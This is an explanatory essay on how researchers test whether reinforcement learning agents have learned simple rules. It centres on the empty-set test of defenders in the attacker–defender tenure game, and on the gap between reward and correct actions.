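# Testing whether reinforcement learning agents have learned simple rules, and why they break them

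## What it means for a trained agent to follow a rule

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that measures how well things have gone, and changes its behaviour to get higher numbers in future. The field's best-known product is AlphaGo, which beat the Go professional Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. Experts had thought such a result was at least ten years away, as Plaat recalls in *Learning to Play* (2026).

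An agent can win most of its games and still make a move that a beginner would avoid. Researchers look for such moves by testing agents against rules of thumb, which are short conditions on behaviour that an observer expects any competent agent to meet. The phrase "learned a rule" is less precise than it seems, and the conclusions researchers can draw from a pass or a failure depend on what they mean by it.

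### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

A small game illustrates the basic terms of reinforcement learning. An agent and an opponent take turns removing one or two stones from a pile of ten, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The state is a complete description of the situation, here the number of stones left when the agent has to move. An action is a choice the agent can make, here taking one stone or two. The reward is the number the agent receives after an action: 0 while the game goes on, +1 for a win, and −1 for a loss. An episode is one complete game.

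A policy is the learned mapping from a state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. "Take one stone, whatever the pile" is a policy, though a poor one. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial on the field's key concepts, defines a policy as "a rule used by an agent to decide what actions to take". In that sense every agent follows a rule. The interesting question is whether the policy also meets rules in another sense, conditions that somebody outside the agent has written down.

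The value of a state is the reward the agent can expect from there onward, given how both players choose their moves. With two stones left and the agent to move, the value is +1 if the agent takes both. If both players toss a coin for every move, the value is 0, because half the time the agent takes both stones and half the time it takes one and leaves the last for its opponent. Actions also have values. With four stones left and good play afterwards, taking one is worth +1 because it leaves three, the opponent must then leave one or two, and the agent takes the rest. Taking two is worth −1. The same reasoning applied to larger piles gives the perfect strategy, which is to leave a multiple of three whenever possible.

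If r₀, r₁, r₂, … are the rewards from a state onward, the state's value is the expectation of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, a slow win is worth as much as a quick one, so the agent has no reason to hurry, even if its slowness looks odd to an observer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17.

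A policy for the stone game fits in a table with ten rows. Go and chess have far too many positions for a table, so designers use a neural network, a function with many adjustable parameters. A policy network takes a state and outputs a probability for each action. A value network takes a state and estimates how well the agent will do from there. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which combines the two in a single network with both outputs. AlphaZero trained by self-play, choosing the moves for both sides. It started with random parameters and chose each move using a search guided by its network. After each game, training moved the value output towards the actual result and the move probabilities towards the search's choices.

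Three training methods come up often. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the value of every available action, and the agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) trains a policy, the actor, alongside a value estimate, the critic, and makes an action more likely when it turns out better than the critic estimated. It is a variant of a method that Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues introduced in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Proximal policy optimization (PPO) also adjusts the policy directly, but limits how far a single update can move it. In the version that worked best in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), the training objective stops improving once a good action's probability rises above 1.2 times its old value, or a bad action's falls below 0.8 times.

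### Conformity, representation and guidance

The claim that an agent has learned a rule can mean any of three things. Conformity, the weakest, means that the agent's actions agree with the rule in the situations tested. Representation means that some pattern of activity inside the network stands for the rule or for the quantity the rule depends on. Guidance means that the network's encoding of the rule produces the actions, so that changing the encoding would change them.

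Suppose someone builds a player for the stone game by tossing a coin for each pile from two to ten and writing "one" or "two" in a table accordingly. Six of these piles (two, four, five, seven, eight and ten) have a right answer, while every move from three, six or nine loses against good play. On average, one such table in 64 gets all six right. A tester who tries that table on every pile up to ten will find that it conforms perfectly to the strategy of leaving multiples of three, even though nothing in it represents divisibility by three and coin tosses settled every entry. If the builder then engraves the perfect strategy inside the box that holds the table, the box contains the rule, but the moves still come from the coin tosses. A player can therefore also contain a representation of a rule without being guided by it.

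The philosopher W. V. Quine drew much the same distinction for human language. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, Quine (1970) imagined two groups of Danish schoolboys who learn English from different grammars that permit exactly the same sentences. Both grammars fit every boy's speech, meaning that they describe it accurately, but each grammar guides only the boys who learned it. Quine reserved "guiding" for people who know a rule and can state it, which is too strict for a network whose only output is a move in a game. He also discussed, with some suspicion, an intermediate idea he attributed to the linguist Noam Chomsky, that speakers heed rules they cannot articulate. Guidance in a trained network would have to be something of this kind. Quine objected that nobody had said what evidence could separate two such hidden rules when both allow the same sentences.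 Researchers who only watch a network's actions face the same problem, but they can also alter part of the network and see which actions change, which Quine's grammarian could not do with a speaker.

Conformity is also a weak claim because any action conforms to infinitely many rules at once, as Yamada (2010) points out in *Rule Following*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes the best-known illustration, Saul Kripke's example of a person who has never added numbers larger than 57. All her past sums agree with addition, but also with "quaddition", an operation that matches addition for smaller numbers and otherwise always gives 5. Kripke's sceptic argues that no fact about her settles which operation she meant. Someone testing a game-playing agent need not go that far, since they can always try a larger pile, but they still face a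 more limited version of the problem. The policy "leave a multiple of three if the pile has ten stones or fewer, and otherwise take one" passes every test up to ten and fails at eleven, where the right move is to take two.

Even someone who cares only about behaviour may have reason to ask whether a rule guides the agent. Correct moves on tested piles don't support conclusions about untested ones unless there is some reason to think that whatever produced those moves will keep producing correct ones. A single failure, however, refutes the claim that the policy conforms everywhere. It also counts against guidance, unless something interfered with the rule on that occasion. It is not evidence against representation, because a network may encode a rule that has no effect on its choice.

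### Average reward and correct actions

Researchers have mostly judged agents by how much reward they collect, rather than by conformity to a rule or anything deeper. Schulman and colleagues, for instance, compared PPO with two other algorithms on 49 Atari games by average reward per episode. Averaged over all of training, PPO came first on 30 games and ACER on 18. Over the last 100 episodes, ACER came first on 28 and PPO on 19. The first average favours fast learning and the second favours good final play. Both measures are useful, but neither shows whether a particular action in a particular state was right.

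The stone game shows how far reward can diverge from correctness. Suppose an agent always removes one stone and moves first from ten against an opponent that removes two whenever it can. The agent faces piles of ten, seven, four and one, and wins every time. Its average reward is +1, the highest possible. But from a pile of two it would take one stone, and the opponent could take the last one and win. An agent that plays the perfect strategy, starting from nine against an equally perfect opponent, loses every game without making a mistake, for an average of −1. Average reward depends on the opponent and the starting positions as well as the policy, and it doesn't measure how the agent would play in states that never come up. It is even less informative about representation or guidance. Suppose a player that calculates remainders happens to move as the lucky coin-toss table does from three,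 six and nine, where no move is right. The two then make the same moves on every pile up to ten and earn the same reward against any given opponent.

The tester needs a task in which somebody already knows the right answer for every state. Pulick, Menkov and colleagues (2023) built one in *Comparing Reinforcement Learning and Human Learning using the Game of Hidden Rules*. A player clears a board by dropping coloured shapes into four buckets, and a rule known only to the researcher determines which bucket will accept which piece. Every move is therefore either permitted or not, and the agents lose one point for each move that is not. Leaving discounting aside, total reward is minus the number of errors. Because the penalty comes with each error rather than at the end of the game, reward matches correctness in the states the agent visits.

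Error-free play does not show which rule a player has learned. Pulick and colleagues give the example of a hidden rule that accepts red and blue pieces in buckets 0 and 1, and green and yellow pieces in buckets 2 and 3. A player who always sends red to 0, blue to 1, green to 2 and yellow to 3 never makes a mistake but is following a narrower rule. The researchers credited a human with understanding a rule after ten correct moves in a row, a streak that guessing produces about once in a million attempts on their basic rules. Such a streak is good evidence that the player is not just guessing, but it shows only that the moves conform to the rule, which is less than understanding it.

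The gap reappears in longer games with a single reward at the end. Raghu, Irpan and colleagues (2018) measured it most clearly, in *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?*. In the game they used, an attacker repeatedly splits its pieces into two sets, a defender destroys one set, and the pieces in the other move up a level. The attacker wins if a piece reaches the top of the board. Mathematicians had worked out perfect play long before, and the defender's strategy requires only a simple weighted count of the pieces, so a program can mark every choice as right or wrong. They point out that in most benchmarks nobody can fully describe the best behaviour, and it is hard to see where a high-scoring agent makes errors.

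With this marking available, Raghu and colleagues trained a defender by reinforcement learning and saved every situation it met. They then trained a second network of the same design on those situations by supervised learning, which means showing the network the correct move each time and adjusting it to match. The supervised network made a larger share of correct moves, but the reinforcement learning agent earned a higher average reward at every difficulty they tried, and its lead grew as the board gained levels.

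The explanation seems to lie in which mistakes each made. The researchers separately counted fatal mistakes, which turn a game where the defender could have forced a win into one that a perfect attacker will win. They also counted terminal mistakes, a broader class that includes failures to profit from an attacker's slip in a game that had been lost. The reinforcement learning agent made far fewer of both, especially on taller boards. Many of its other errors presumably did little harm, since the defender can often depart from the perfect strategy and keep a winning position. A bare count of correct actions therefore gives a harmless departure the same weight as one that loses the game. In a solved game, a tester can work out how each wrong action affected the defender's position.

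Raghu and colleagues also checked the simplest rule of thumb in the game, and found that trained defenders sometimes broke it by destroying an empty set and sparing the one with pieces in it. When a strong agent breaks such an obvious rule, the fault may lie with the agent or with the expectation that it would follow the rule. The agent that always takes one stone is an example. Taking one from a pile of two is a blunder in the stone game, so the agent is flawed if it was meant to play that game. But suppose it plays only against the opponent described above, always from ten stones. Once it has settled on taking one stone from piles of ten, seven and four, it wins every game without meeting a pile of two, so its reward does not depend on what it would do there. Whether it failed to learn its task depends on whether the task was to play the stone game or to beat that one opponent.

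## The empty-set test in the attacker–defender game

Raghu and colleagues published their experiment in July 2018 at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They wanted a game with a known best action in every position and a difficulty they could adjust. They found both in combinatorial games that Paul Erdős and John Selfridge studied in 1973 and Joel Spencer treated more generally in 1994. Spencer's attacker–defender game is also called the tenure game, in which the attacker is a head of department who wants somebody to get a permanent post. Every year the head divides the staff into two groups, and the dean promotes one group by a rank and fires the other.

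### The game and its potential

The board has levels numbered from 0 to K, and pieces can start on any level below the top. On each turn the defender destroys one of the attacker's two sets, A or B, and the other climbs a level. The attacker wins if a piece reaches level K, and the defender wins when no pieces remain. Because every surviving piece climbs on every turn, a game lasts at most K turns. The two sets can differ in size, and one can be empty.

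If all the pieces start at level 0, the defender only has to count the pieces in each set and destroy the larger set. This at least halves the number of pieces each turn, so the defender can win whenever there are fewer than 2^K pieces at the start. With K = 5 and 31 pieces, an attacker that splits as evenly as possible has 15 pieces left after the first turn, then 7, then 3, then 1. That last piece is on level 4, one step from the top. The attacker can't divide it, so one set contains the piece and the other is empty. The defender wins only if it destroys the set with the piece.

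Counting the pieces is not enough when they stand on different levels, because a piece near the top is more dangerous than one near the bottom. To measure the danger, imagine a defender that tosses a coin each turn to choose which set to destroy. A piece at level l must survive K − l tosses to reach the top, so its chance is 2^−(K − l), whichever set the attacker puts it in each turn. The potential of a position is the sum of these chances over all its pieces, which equals the average number of pieces that would reach the top against this defender. With K = 5, a piece contributes 1/32 at level 0, and its contribution doubles with each level to 1/2 at level 4.

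By Spencer's theorem, the defender can force a win if the potential is below 1, and the attacker can if it is 1 or more. One argument for the defender's half uses only the coin-tosser. If fewer than one piece gets through on average, in some games no piece gets through, so no attacker strategy beats the coin-tosser every time. The game has no draws, and in a finite game of this kind one player must be able to force a win. That player cannot be the attacker, so it is the defender.

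This argument proves that a winning strategy exists but doesn't identify one. One such strategy is to destroy whichever set has the higher potential. Let φ(A) and φ(B) be the potentials of the two sets, and suppose that φ(A) + φ(B) < 1 and φ(A) ≥ φ(B). The defender destroys A. Each piece in B then moves up a level, which doubles its contribution, so the new potential is 2φ(B). Since φ(B) ≤ φ(A), this is at most φ(A) + φ(B), which was below 1. The potential therefore stays below 1 for the rest of the game. A single piece at level K would have a potential of 1, so no piece ever gets there, and the board is empty after at most K turns.

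For the attacker's half, suppose the potential is at least 1 and the attacker can divide the pieces into two sets with potentials of at least 1/2 each. Whichever set the defender destroys, the potential of the other doubles to at least 1. The board therefore never empties, and since the surviving pieces keep moving up, one of them must reach the top.

Raghu and colleagues proved that the attacker can always find such a division by working down the board from the highest pieces, adding up their contributions, and stopping when the total reaches 1/2. The total cannot skip past 1/2 because each new piece contributes no more than the pieces before it, and both 1/2 and the total so far are whole-number multiples of its contribution. With this method, the attacker only chooses where to cut the board, whereas in Spencer's construction it chooses how many pieces to take from every level. This simpler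 choice made it practical to train attackers as well as defenders.

The defender can lose a winnable game by destroying the wrong set once. On a board with K = 5, three pieces at level 3 and one at level 2, the potential is 0.875, so the defender can force a win. Suppose the attacker puts two of the level-3 pieces in A, for a potential of 0.5, and the other two pieces in B, for a potential of 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375. Both sets contain two pieces, so the defender cannot choose between them by counting. If it destroys A, the pieces in B climb to levels 4 and 3, and the potential is 0.75. If it destroys B, the pieces in A climb to level 4, and the potential is 1. The attacker then puts one piece in each set, and the piece the defender doesn't destroy reaches the top.

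If the defender chooses correctly, the attacker's best reply is to separate the two remaining pieces. The defender destroys the one at level 4, and the other climbs from level 3 to level 4. One piece is now left, and the defender must again choose between that piece and an empty set.

### A perfect strategy with no hidden layers

The defender's input is a list of 2(K + 1) numbers, the count of pieces at each level in A followed by the count at each level in B. The perfect strategy multiplies each count by its level's contribution to the potential, adds up the results for each set, and subtracts B's total from A's. The defender destroys A if the difference is positive and B if it is negative. The difference is a linear function of the input, a sum of the counts multiplied by fixed weights, so a network with no hidden layers can compute it. The strategy needs no memory of earlier turns and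 no search through later ones.

The empty-set rule follows because, if B is empty, its half of the sum is zero and any piece in A makes the answer positive. The rule is far less demanding than perfect play, since a defender only has to treat a piece as worse than no piece, and the sizes of the weights don't matter. A defender that destroys the set with more pieces, regardless of their levels, always obeys the rule. But with K = 5, it would destroy two pieces at level 0, spare one at level 4, and lose immediately.

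### How the defenders trained

Raghu and colleagues could make the game harder for a defender by raising the potential of the starting position towards 1, which leaves less room for error, or by adding levels. More levels make games longer, so the defender waits longer to find out whether it has won or lost, and the number of possible positions grows faster than exponentially with K. For each setting, the program drew random starting positions from a distribution with the chosen potential.

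They trained defenders with PPO, A2C and DQN from OpenAI Baselines, a public collection of reinforcement learning code, and ran each algorithm with three random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random elements of a training run, such as the network's initial parameters, so runs with different seeds show how much the outcome depends on chance.

Because the perfect strategy is linear, they tried linear networks first. PPO and A2C had trouble with the harder settings and did better with deeper networks. DQN did surprisingly well with a linear network, although a deeper one made its results somewhat more consistent. For their main experiments they used two hidden layers of 300 units each. At K = 5, a policy network of this size has about 95,000 adjustable parameters, while the perfect strategy needs only twelve weights. They found that layer width made little difference, but one or two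 hidden layers worked noticeably better than none.

Linear networks may do poorly because differences in potential are small. In the worked turn above, the two sets differ by 0.125. If a network converts that difference to a probability with the standard function, it destroys the right set only about 53% of the time. Scaling up all its weights by the same factor would raise that percentage, but the network has to learn the scale in training. In an early version of the paper, Raghu and colleagues gave the linear network a temperature, an extra parameter that rescales its scores before they become probabilities. It still did worse than networks with one or two hidden layers.

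These results rule out limited network capacity, the simplest explanation for why a defender would destroy an empty set in this game. Even the smallest network tested could have represented perfect play, which includes following the empty-set rule.

The deeper networks had trouble with the harder settings too. PPO held up best as K grew. A2C's results varied most between settings and were the worst overall.

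The defenders trained against attackers that followed a fixed procedure. The optimal attacker splits the pieces into two sets with potentials as equal as possible. If the split is exactly even, the defender gains nothing by choosing well. For example, a position with potential 0.95 is split into two sets of 0.475 each. The defender destroys one, and the potential of the other then doubles to 0.95.

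The other strategy, which Raghu and colleagues call disjoint support, deliberately makes uneven splits. On each turn, the attacker aims to give the smaller set a randomly chosen 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the total potential. If the defender destroys the larger set, the potential falls by at least a fifth, from 0.95 to 0.76 or lower. If it destroys the smaller set instead, the potential rises to at least 1.14, and the attacker can force a win. In theory this attacker is easier to beat, because the right choice is clearer and each one increases the defender's safety margin.

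In the first experiments, the attacker mostly played optimally but occasionally used the uneven splits so the defender would see varied positions. Later, Raghu and colleagues trained defenders against the optimal attacker alone, with a starting potential of 0.95 and K set to 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. These defenders did well against the optimal attacker, but their reward fell against the disjoint support attacker. This drop led the researchers to ask whether the defenders had learned any simple rules of thumb.

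### One piece against none

They tested the empty-set rule one piece at a time. A board with levels 0 to K has K + 1 possible sets that contain exactly one piece. They paired each of these with the empty set, gave the pair to the trained defender, and recorded which set it destroyed. The violation rate is the share of pairs in which the defender destroyed the empty set instead of the piece. With K = 5 there are six pairs, and with K = 20 there are 21.

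Raghu and colleagues called the violations surprising and found that they became more common for larger K. They plotted the violation rate against K but gave no percentages in the text, which covers the violations in one short paragraph of an appendix.

Using single pieces suits the game because an optimal attacker offers an empty set only when one piece remains. With two or more pieces, it can always make a more even split by putting something on each side. A defender may have to choose between a lone piece and an empty set at the end of a game it has otherwise played perfectly, as in the game with 31 pieces.

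For a linear defender, the full test checks the sign of the weight for each level in A. Suppose the defender adds up its weighted inputs with no constant term and destroys A when the total is positive. If A holds one piece at level l and B is empty, the total is the weight for level l in A, so the defender passes if that weight is positive and fails if it is negative. A linear defender that passes at every level will also destroy any larger set in A when B is empty, because a sum of positive numbers is positive. This guarantee does not extend to a network with hidden layers, where the effect of one piece can depend on which others are present. Such a network could pass all K + 1 tests and still destroy an empty set instead of a group of six pieces.

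Some of the test pairs never occur in a game. A piece at level K has already won for the attacker, so no defender ever has to decide whether to destroy it, and training gives the network no information about what to do with that input. A lone piece at level 0 can occur only as a starting position, and a game that starts near a potential of 1 cannot start there. At least two of the six pairs at K = 5 are therefore unlike anything a defender trained on such games has seen. Violations on those two pairs would be weak evidence about how the defender plays. They probably don't explain the reported rise, though, because the two pairs make up a third of the test at K = 5 and less than a tenth at K = 20.

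The rate is a share of pairs, and the number of pairs grows with the board, so the number of failures rises faster than the rate. Even if the share had stayed the same between K = 5 and K = 20, the defender would have failed on three and a half times as many levels. Each point on the plot presumably comes from defenders trained on a board of that height, because the length of the input depends on K and a network built for six levels cannot take a board with 21 levels without some adjustment. The result would then mean that defenders trained on taller boards learned the rule less well, not that a single defender gets worse as the board grows. Several explanations are possible, and some involve how little a piece at the bottom of a tall board contributes to the potential.

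A single violation shows that the defender does not play perfectly on every input. How serious the violation is depends on the level of the spared piece. A defender that spares a lone piece at level K − 1 loses immediately, whereas one that spares a piece near the bottom will usually have later chances to destroy it. Raghu and colleagues report only one rate for each board height, so their results do not separate the two cases.

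### Confidence in wrong choices

In the second check in the same appendix, Raghu and colleagues asked whether a defender was more confident in its choice when the two sets differed greatly in potential, and close to fifty-fifty when they were nearly equal. They described this as a question of calibration, meaning only that confidence should grow with the difference in potential. The word more often means that a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that events it rates at 80% happen about 80% of the time.

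They plotted the defender's confidence against the true difference in potential, marking right choices in green and wrong ones in red. Over a wide range, confidence rose with the difference. They found it remarkable that even defenders that chose the wrong set tended to be more confident when the difference was larger.

A systematic error fits this pattern better than random noise does. A defender that computed the potential with a little random noise would make most of its mistakes when the sets were nearly equal, and it should have low confidence in its rare mistakes on lopsided choices. By contrast, suppose a linear defender with K = 5 has learned every weight correctly except the one for level 2, which has the right size but the wrong sign, and that it multiplies its score by ten before turning it into a probability. Offered one piece at level 2 against an empty set, it destroys the empty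 set with a probability of about 78%. With four such pieces, the true difference in potential grows from 1/8 to 1/2, and the probability of the wrong choice rises to over 99%.

Raghu and colleagues did not investigate whether anything like this happened in their networks, which were not linear in most of the experiments. Still, the finding suggests that a defender's confidence is a limited guide to its errors. Someone who reviewed only the moves on which the defender was unsure would catch errors when the two sets had similar potentials, but could miss confident errors when the potentials were far apart, where the wrong choice raises the potential most.

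The confidence result also suggests that the networks had learned something related to the potential, since their outputs varied with the difference between the two sets. But this behavioural result is weak evidence that any part of the network represents the potential itself. A defender that just became more confident as the board filled up with high pieces could produce much the same pattern.

It would help to know how confident the defenders were in the empty-set test. A piece at level 0 has a potential of 1/32 when K = 5, but less than one in a million when K = 20. If confidence tracks the potential difference even at such small values, the defender should be nearly indifferent between that piece and an empty set. The published violation rate counts a 51% preference for destroying the empty set the same as a 99% preference, so it could consist of either. A 51% preference might disappear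 with slightly longer training, while a 99% preference would mean that the defender had learned something false about the game.

### Missing details and replication

Raghu and colleagues do not say which algorithm trained the defenders in the empty-set plot. This matters because the algorithms differed in how well and how consistently they played, and because DQN outputs values while PPO and A2C output probabilities. The caption describes the failing sets as ones that the defender valued less than the empty set, which suggests DQN, but it then defines the measure in terms of which set the defender picked, and that definition would fit any of the three.

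They also don't give the number of seeds. The test covers every possible single-piece set, so the violation rate for a given defender has no sampling error. All the uncertainty comes from training, and measuring it requires repeated runs. In their main experiments with deeper networks, they used three seeds and showed the lowest, average and highest results. If the empty-set plot uses only one run at each K, part of its rise could be due to chance.

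They also leave out the starting potential and the attacker used to train the defenders. The defenders may well have been the ones trained against the optimal attacker from a potential of 0.95, since the test was a response to the poor results against the disjoint support attacker, but this is a guess. The choice of attacker could affect the result because it determines which positions a defender encounters in training. They also do not say whether they made A empty, B empty, or each in turn. The network receives the two sets through separate inputs, so it could handle a lone piece correctly in one set and wrongly in the other.

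Nobody appears to have published a replication of the empty-set test. One would take little compute or programming by machine-learning standards, since the networks are small and the rules of the game are short. A useful replication would train several defenders at each K with each algorithm, put the empty set on each side in turn, and report the probability of each choice level by level. The evidence that violations become more common as the board grows currently consists of one plot from one group, which only partly described the conditions of its experiment.

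## Rules an observer expects and rules the reward requires

A defender that destroys an empty set and spares a piece has made a pointless choice, but it may still win every winnable game. How bad the choice is depends on how the broken rule relates to the reward. A rule is sound if it follows from the task itself, so that breaking it is an error rather than a matter of taste. Many kinds of rule seem obvious to observers, but only some of those rules are sound in every situation they cover.

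### Kinds of rule

One action strictly dominates another if it leads to a better result whatever the opponent does afterwards. In the stone game, a player facing a pile of two wins by taking both stones and loses by taking one, whoever the opponent is. Taking one is therefore an error if piles of two are part of the player's task.

Weak dominance is a less demanding condition, under which the better action is never worse than the alternative and is better in some circumstances. With four stones left, a player that takes one and plays well afterwards always wins. Taking two loses to a careful opponent but beats one that only ever removes a single stone. Against that second opponent, both actions earn the same reward, so no amount of reward data would reveal the weaker choice.

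A trivial-case rule covers situations so simple that the right action needs no calculation. "Trivial" describes how easily an observer can see the right action, not how much depends on it. Taking both stones from a pile of two is trivial and decides the game. Choosing between an empty set and a piece at the bottom of a tall board is just as trivial, but a wrong choice matters less because the defender will have many more chances to destroy the piece.

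Symmetry rules are invariants, properties that should hold of a policy across a class of situations. For instance, if somebody swaps the contents of A and B, the defender's choice should swap too. *Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Tug-of-War, a strategy game in which two players send troops along a top lane and a bottom lane. Swapping the lanes should not change an agent's estimate of who will win. Mirrored positions have the same true value, so if the estimates differ, at least one is wrong.

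Asymmetric choices are harder to judge. If each of two mirrored positions has a single best action, an agent whose choices don't mirror each other has made at least one error. But when two actions are equally good, asymmetry is harmless and sometimes unavoidable. If A and B hold identical pieces, swapping them leaves the position unchanged, so a defender that always makes the same choice in the same position cannot switch its choice as symmetry would require.

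Under a monotonicity rule, more of something should push a choice or an estimate in only one direction. For example, a defender that destroys A should still destroy A after a piece is added to it. The perfect strategy obeys this rule because an extra piece can only raise A's potential, which measures how dangerous its pieces are. A defender that switches to destroying B has therefore departed from the perfect strategy at least once, before or after the addition, though such a departure need not lose the game. A monotonicity rule can be false even when it seems obvious. In the stone game, the player to move can force a win from a pile of four, five or seven stones but not from six, so neither a larger nor a smaller pile is always better.

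Heuristics are rules that are only usually right. "Destroy the set with more pieces" usually works for a defender, but it fails when one set has two pieces at the bottom of the board and the other has one piece just below the top. A perfect defender would break the heuristic there, so a violation can be a sign of skill. Lam and colleagues built a system for checking the predictions of agents that plan ahead, and they allow rules that "always or typically hold". In Tug-of-War, a base can never regain health. That rule always holds, so any prediction that breaks it is an error. If a rule only typically holds, somebody has to examine the situation before calling a violation a mistake.

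### The cost of sparing a lone piece

If the reward depends only on who wins, the empty-set rule is mostly a case of weak rather than strict dominance, even though destroying nothing seems worse than destroying a piece in every circumstance. Raghu and colleagues did not calculate how much each violation reduces the reward, but the rules of the game are enough to calculate this.

Suppose the defender must choose between a set holding the only remaining piece, at level l below the top, and an empty set. If the defender destroys the piece, the defender wins. If it destroys the empty set, the piece moves up to level l + 1. When l = K − 1, this is the top of the board and the attacker wins. At any lower level, the game continues with a single piece whose potential is 2^−(K − l − 1), which is at most 1/2, and the defender can still force a win by destroying the piece on the next turn. In that case,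 sparing the piece breaks the rule but doesn't change the best outcome the defender can achieve.

The empty-set test has K + 1 pairs. In one pair, the piece is at level K and the attacker has already won. In another, the piece is at level K − 1 and the defender's choice decides the game. In the other K − 1 pairs, the defender can spare the piece and still win by playing correctly afterwards.

| K | Pairs in the test | Game already lost | Choice decides the game | Violation is costless | Costless share |
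|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 67% |
| 10 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 82% |
| 20 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 19 | 90% |

A defender could therefore win every winnable game and still fail the test on every pair but one, giving a violation rate of 83% at K = 5 and 95% at K = 20. If it instead chose correctly at level K − 1 and chose at random between the two options in every other pair, its average violation rate would be 42% at K = 5 and 48% at K = 20. The mix of pairs in the test can thus explain a gentle rise in violations on taller boards, but not a steep one.

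The chance that sparing a piece loses the game depends on how likely the defender is to spare it again. Suppose the defender obeys the rule with probability p at each later level, independently. After it spares a piece at level l, the piece reaches the top only if the defender also spares it at each of the K − l − 1 levels from l + 1 to K − 1, so the violation adds (1 − p)^(K − l − 1) to the probability of losing. With p = 0.9, this is 10% for a piece at level K − 2, 1% at level K − 3, and one in ten billion at level K − 11. With p = 0.5, the defender chooses at random each turn, and the formula gives the piece's potential after it moves up a level.

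The formula applies to a defender that samples its choices from learned probabilities. A defender that always makes the same choice in the same position loses to a lone piece only if it fails at every level from the piece's starting point up to K − 1. If it destroys a lone piece in either set at level K − 1, it never loses a game of this kind, even if it fails at every lower level. One failure at level K − 1 is therefore more serious than failures at all the lower levels, though each failure adds the same amount to the violation rate.

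### Discounts and rewards for each turn

These calculations assume that a late win is worth as much as an early one. Raghu and colleagues describe the reward as a win/loss signal that becomes sparser as games get longer, which suggests that the defender received no reward until the game ended. They don't report a discount factor or a reward for each turn, either of which could change whether the empty-set rule is sound.

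With a discount factor of 0.99, a win on the current turn is worth 1 and a win on the next turn is worth 0.99, so sparing a lone piece for one turn lowers the value of the win by 0.01. If K = 20 and the defender lets a piece climb from level 0 to level 19 before destroying it, the win is worth 0.83. With this discounting, destroying the piece is strictly better than sparing it at every level below the top, so each violation is an error as measured by the reward.

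A penalty of 0.01 is small, but it can be far larger than the drop in expected reward from the added risk of losing. For example, on a board with K = 20, a defender with p = 0.9 that spares a piece at level 10 once lowers its expected undiscounted reward by only two billionths, if a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1.

Raghu and colleagues trained their defenders with OpenAI Baselines, where the default discount factor depends on the algorithm. It is 0.99 in a later version of the library's PPO code, *ppo2.py*, and 1, meaning no discount, for DQN. DQN estimates the value of each action by assuming that the agent will choose the highest-valued action from then on. If the estimates were accurate and there were no discount, destroying a lone piece and sparing it would have the same value at any level below K − 1, so the slightest error in the network's estimates would determine the choice.

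If Raghu and colleagues kept these defaults, a violation by a PPO defender would mean that training had missed a small available gain, while a violation by a DQN defender might just mean that the network had broken a tie in a way that looks odd to an observer. Without knowing the settings or which algorithm produced the empty-set plot, we can't tell which explanation applies to the published result.

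A reward for each turn could encourage the defender either to obey the rule or to break it. If the defender lost 0.01 for every turn the game lasted, it would have a reason to obey the rule at every level below the top. But if it gained 0.01 for every turn it survived, its best policy would be to let a lone piece climb to level K − 1 and only then destroy it. An observer would see the defender repeatedly break an obvious rule while earning the highest possible reward.

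### Wrong moves that lose and wrong moves that don't

The defender can also break the rule harmlessly on turns when both sets contain pieces. The perfect strategy is to destroy the set with the higher potential, but the defender can often still win after destroying the other one. If A has a potential of 0.48 and B has 0.46, destroying A leaves a potential of 0.92 after the surviving pieces climb, and destroying B leaves 0.96. Both are below 1, so the defender can force a win in either case.

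Raghu and colleagues defined two classes of mistake with worse consequences. Let A be the set with the higher potential and B the other. The defender makes a terminal mistake if it destroys B when φ(A) is at least 0.5 and φ(B) is below 0.5. The surviving pieces then climb to a potential of at least 1, so a perfect attacker wins. If the defender had destroyed A, the remaining potential would have been below 1 and the defender could have forced a win.

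A fatal mistake is a terminal mistake made when φ(A) + φ(B) is below 1, so the defender already had a forced win at the start of the turn. In the earlier example with potentials of 0.5 and 0.375, destroying the smaller set was fatal. If the potentials are instead 0.7 and 0.4, the total is 1.1, and the attacker could have forced a win by dividing its pieces more evenly. A defender that destroys the set worth 0.4 fails to take advantage of the attacker's error, which is a terminal mistake but not a fatal one.

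An empty set has a potential of 0, so destroying it and sparing a group of pieces is a terminal mistake only when the group's potential is 0.5 or more. A single piece that is still climbing has that much potential only at level K − 1. A defender could therefore break the empty-set rule often but rarely make a terminal mistake.

This distinction helps explain why the supervised network chose correctly more often than the reinforcement learning agent but earned less reward. Supervised training counted confusing 0.48 with 0.46 as a wrong answer, just like throwing away a won game, while reinforcement learning counted only the result of the game. Raghu and colleagues suggest that the reinforcement learning agent earned more because it made fewer terminal and fatal mistakes.

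Other researchers had already compared supervised and reinforcement learning in Go, but there the supervised network learned to match human moves, which are not always the best. In the attacker–defender game, every answer the supervised network learned from was provably correct, so errors in its training data cannot explain why it earned less reward.

In an early version of the paper, Raghu and colleagues compared the networks' accuracy by the number of moves left in the game. The reinforcement learning agent was more accurate in the last couple of moves and for most of the earlier game. The supervised network was more accurate for about a third of the game, towards the end but before the final moves. They thought potentials were probably easier to tell apart in that stretch, and conjectured that reinforcement learning concentrates on the moves that matter for winning.

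A lone piece just below the top is a typical final position, so the agent's accuracy on the last moves is relevant to the empty-set test. The agent may have handled that pair well and failed mainly on harmless pairs, but a single violation rate does not distinguish between them.

The difference in reward may have another explanation. The supervised network learned only from positions that the reinforcement learning agent had reached, so its mistakes could lead to unfamiliar positions where it might play worse. Raghu and colleagues did not separate this effect from the difference in what the two methods train a network to do.

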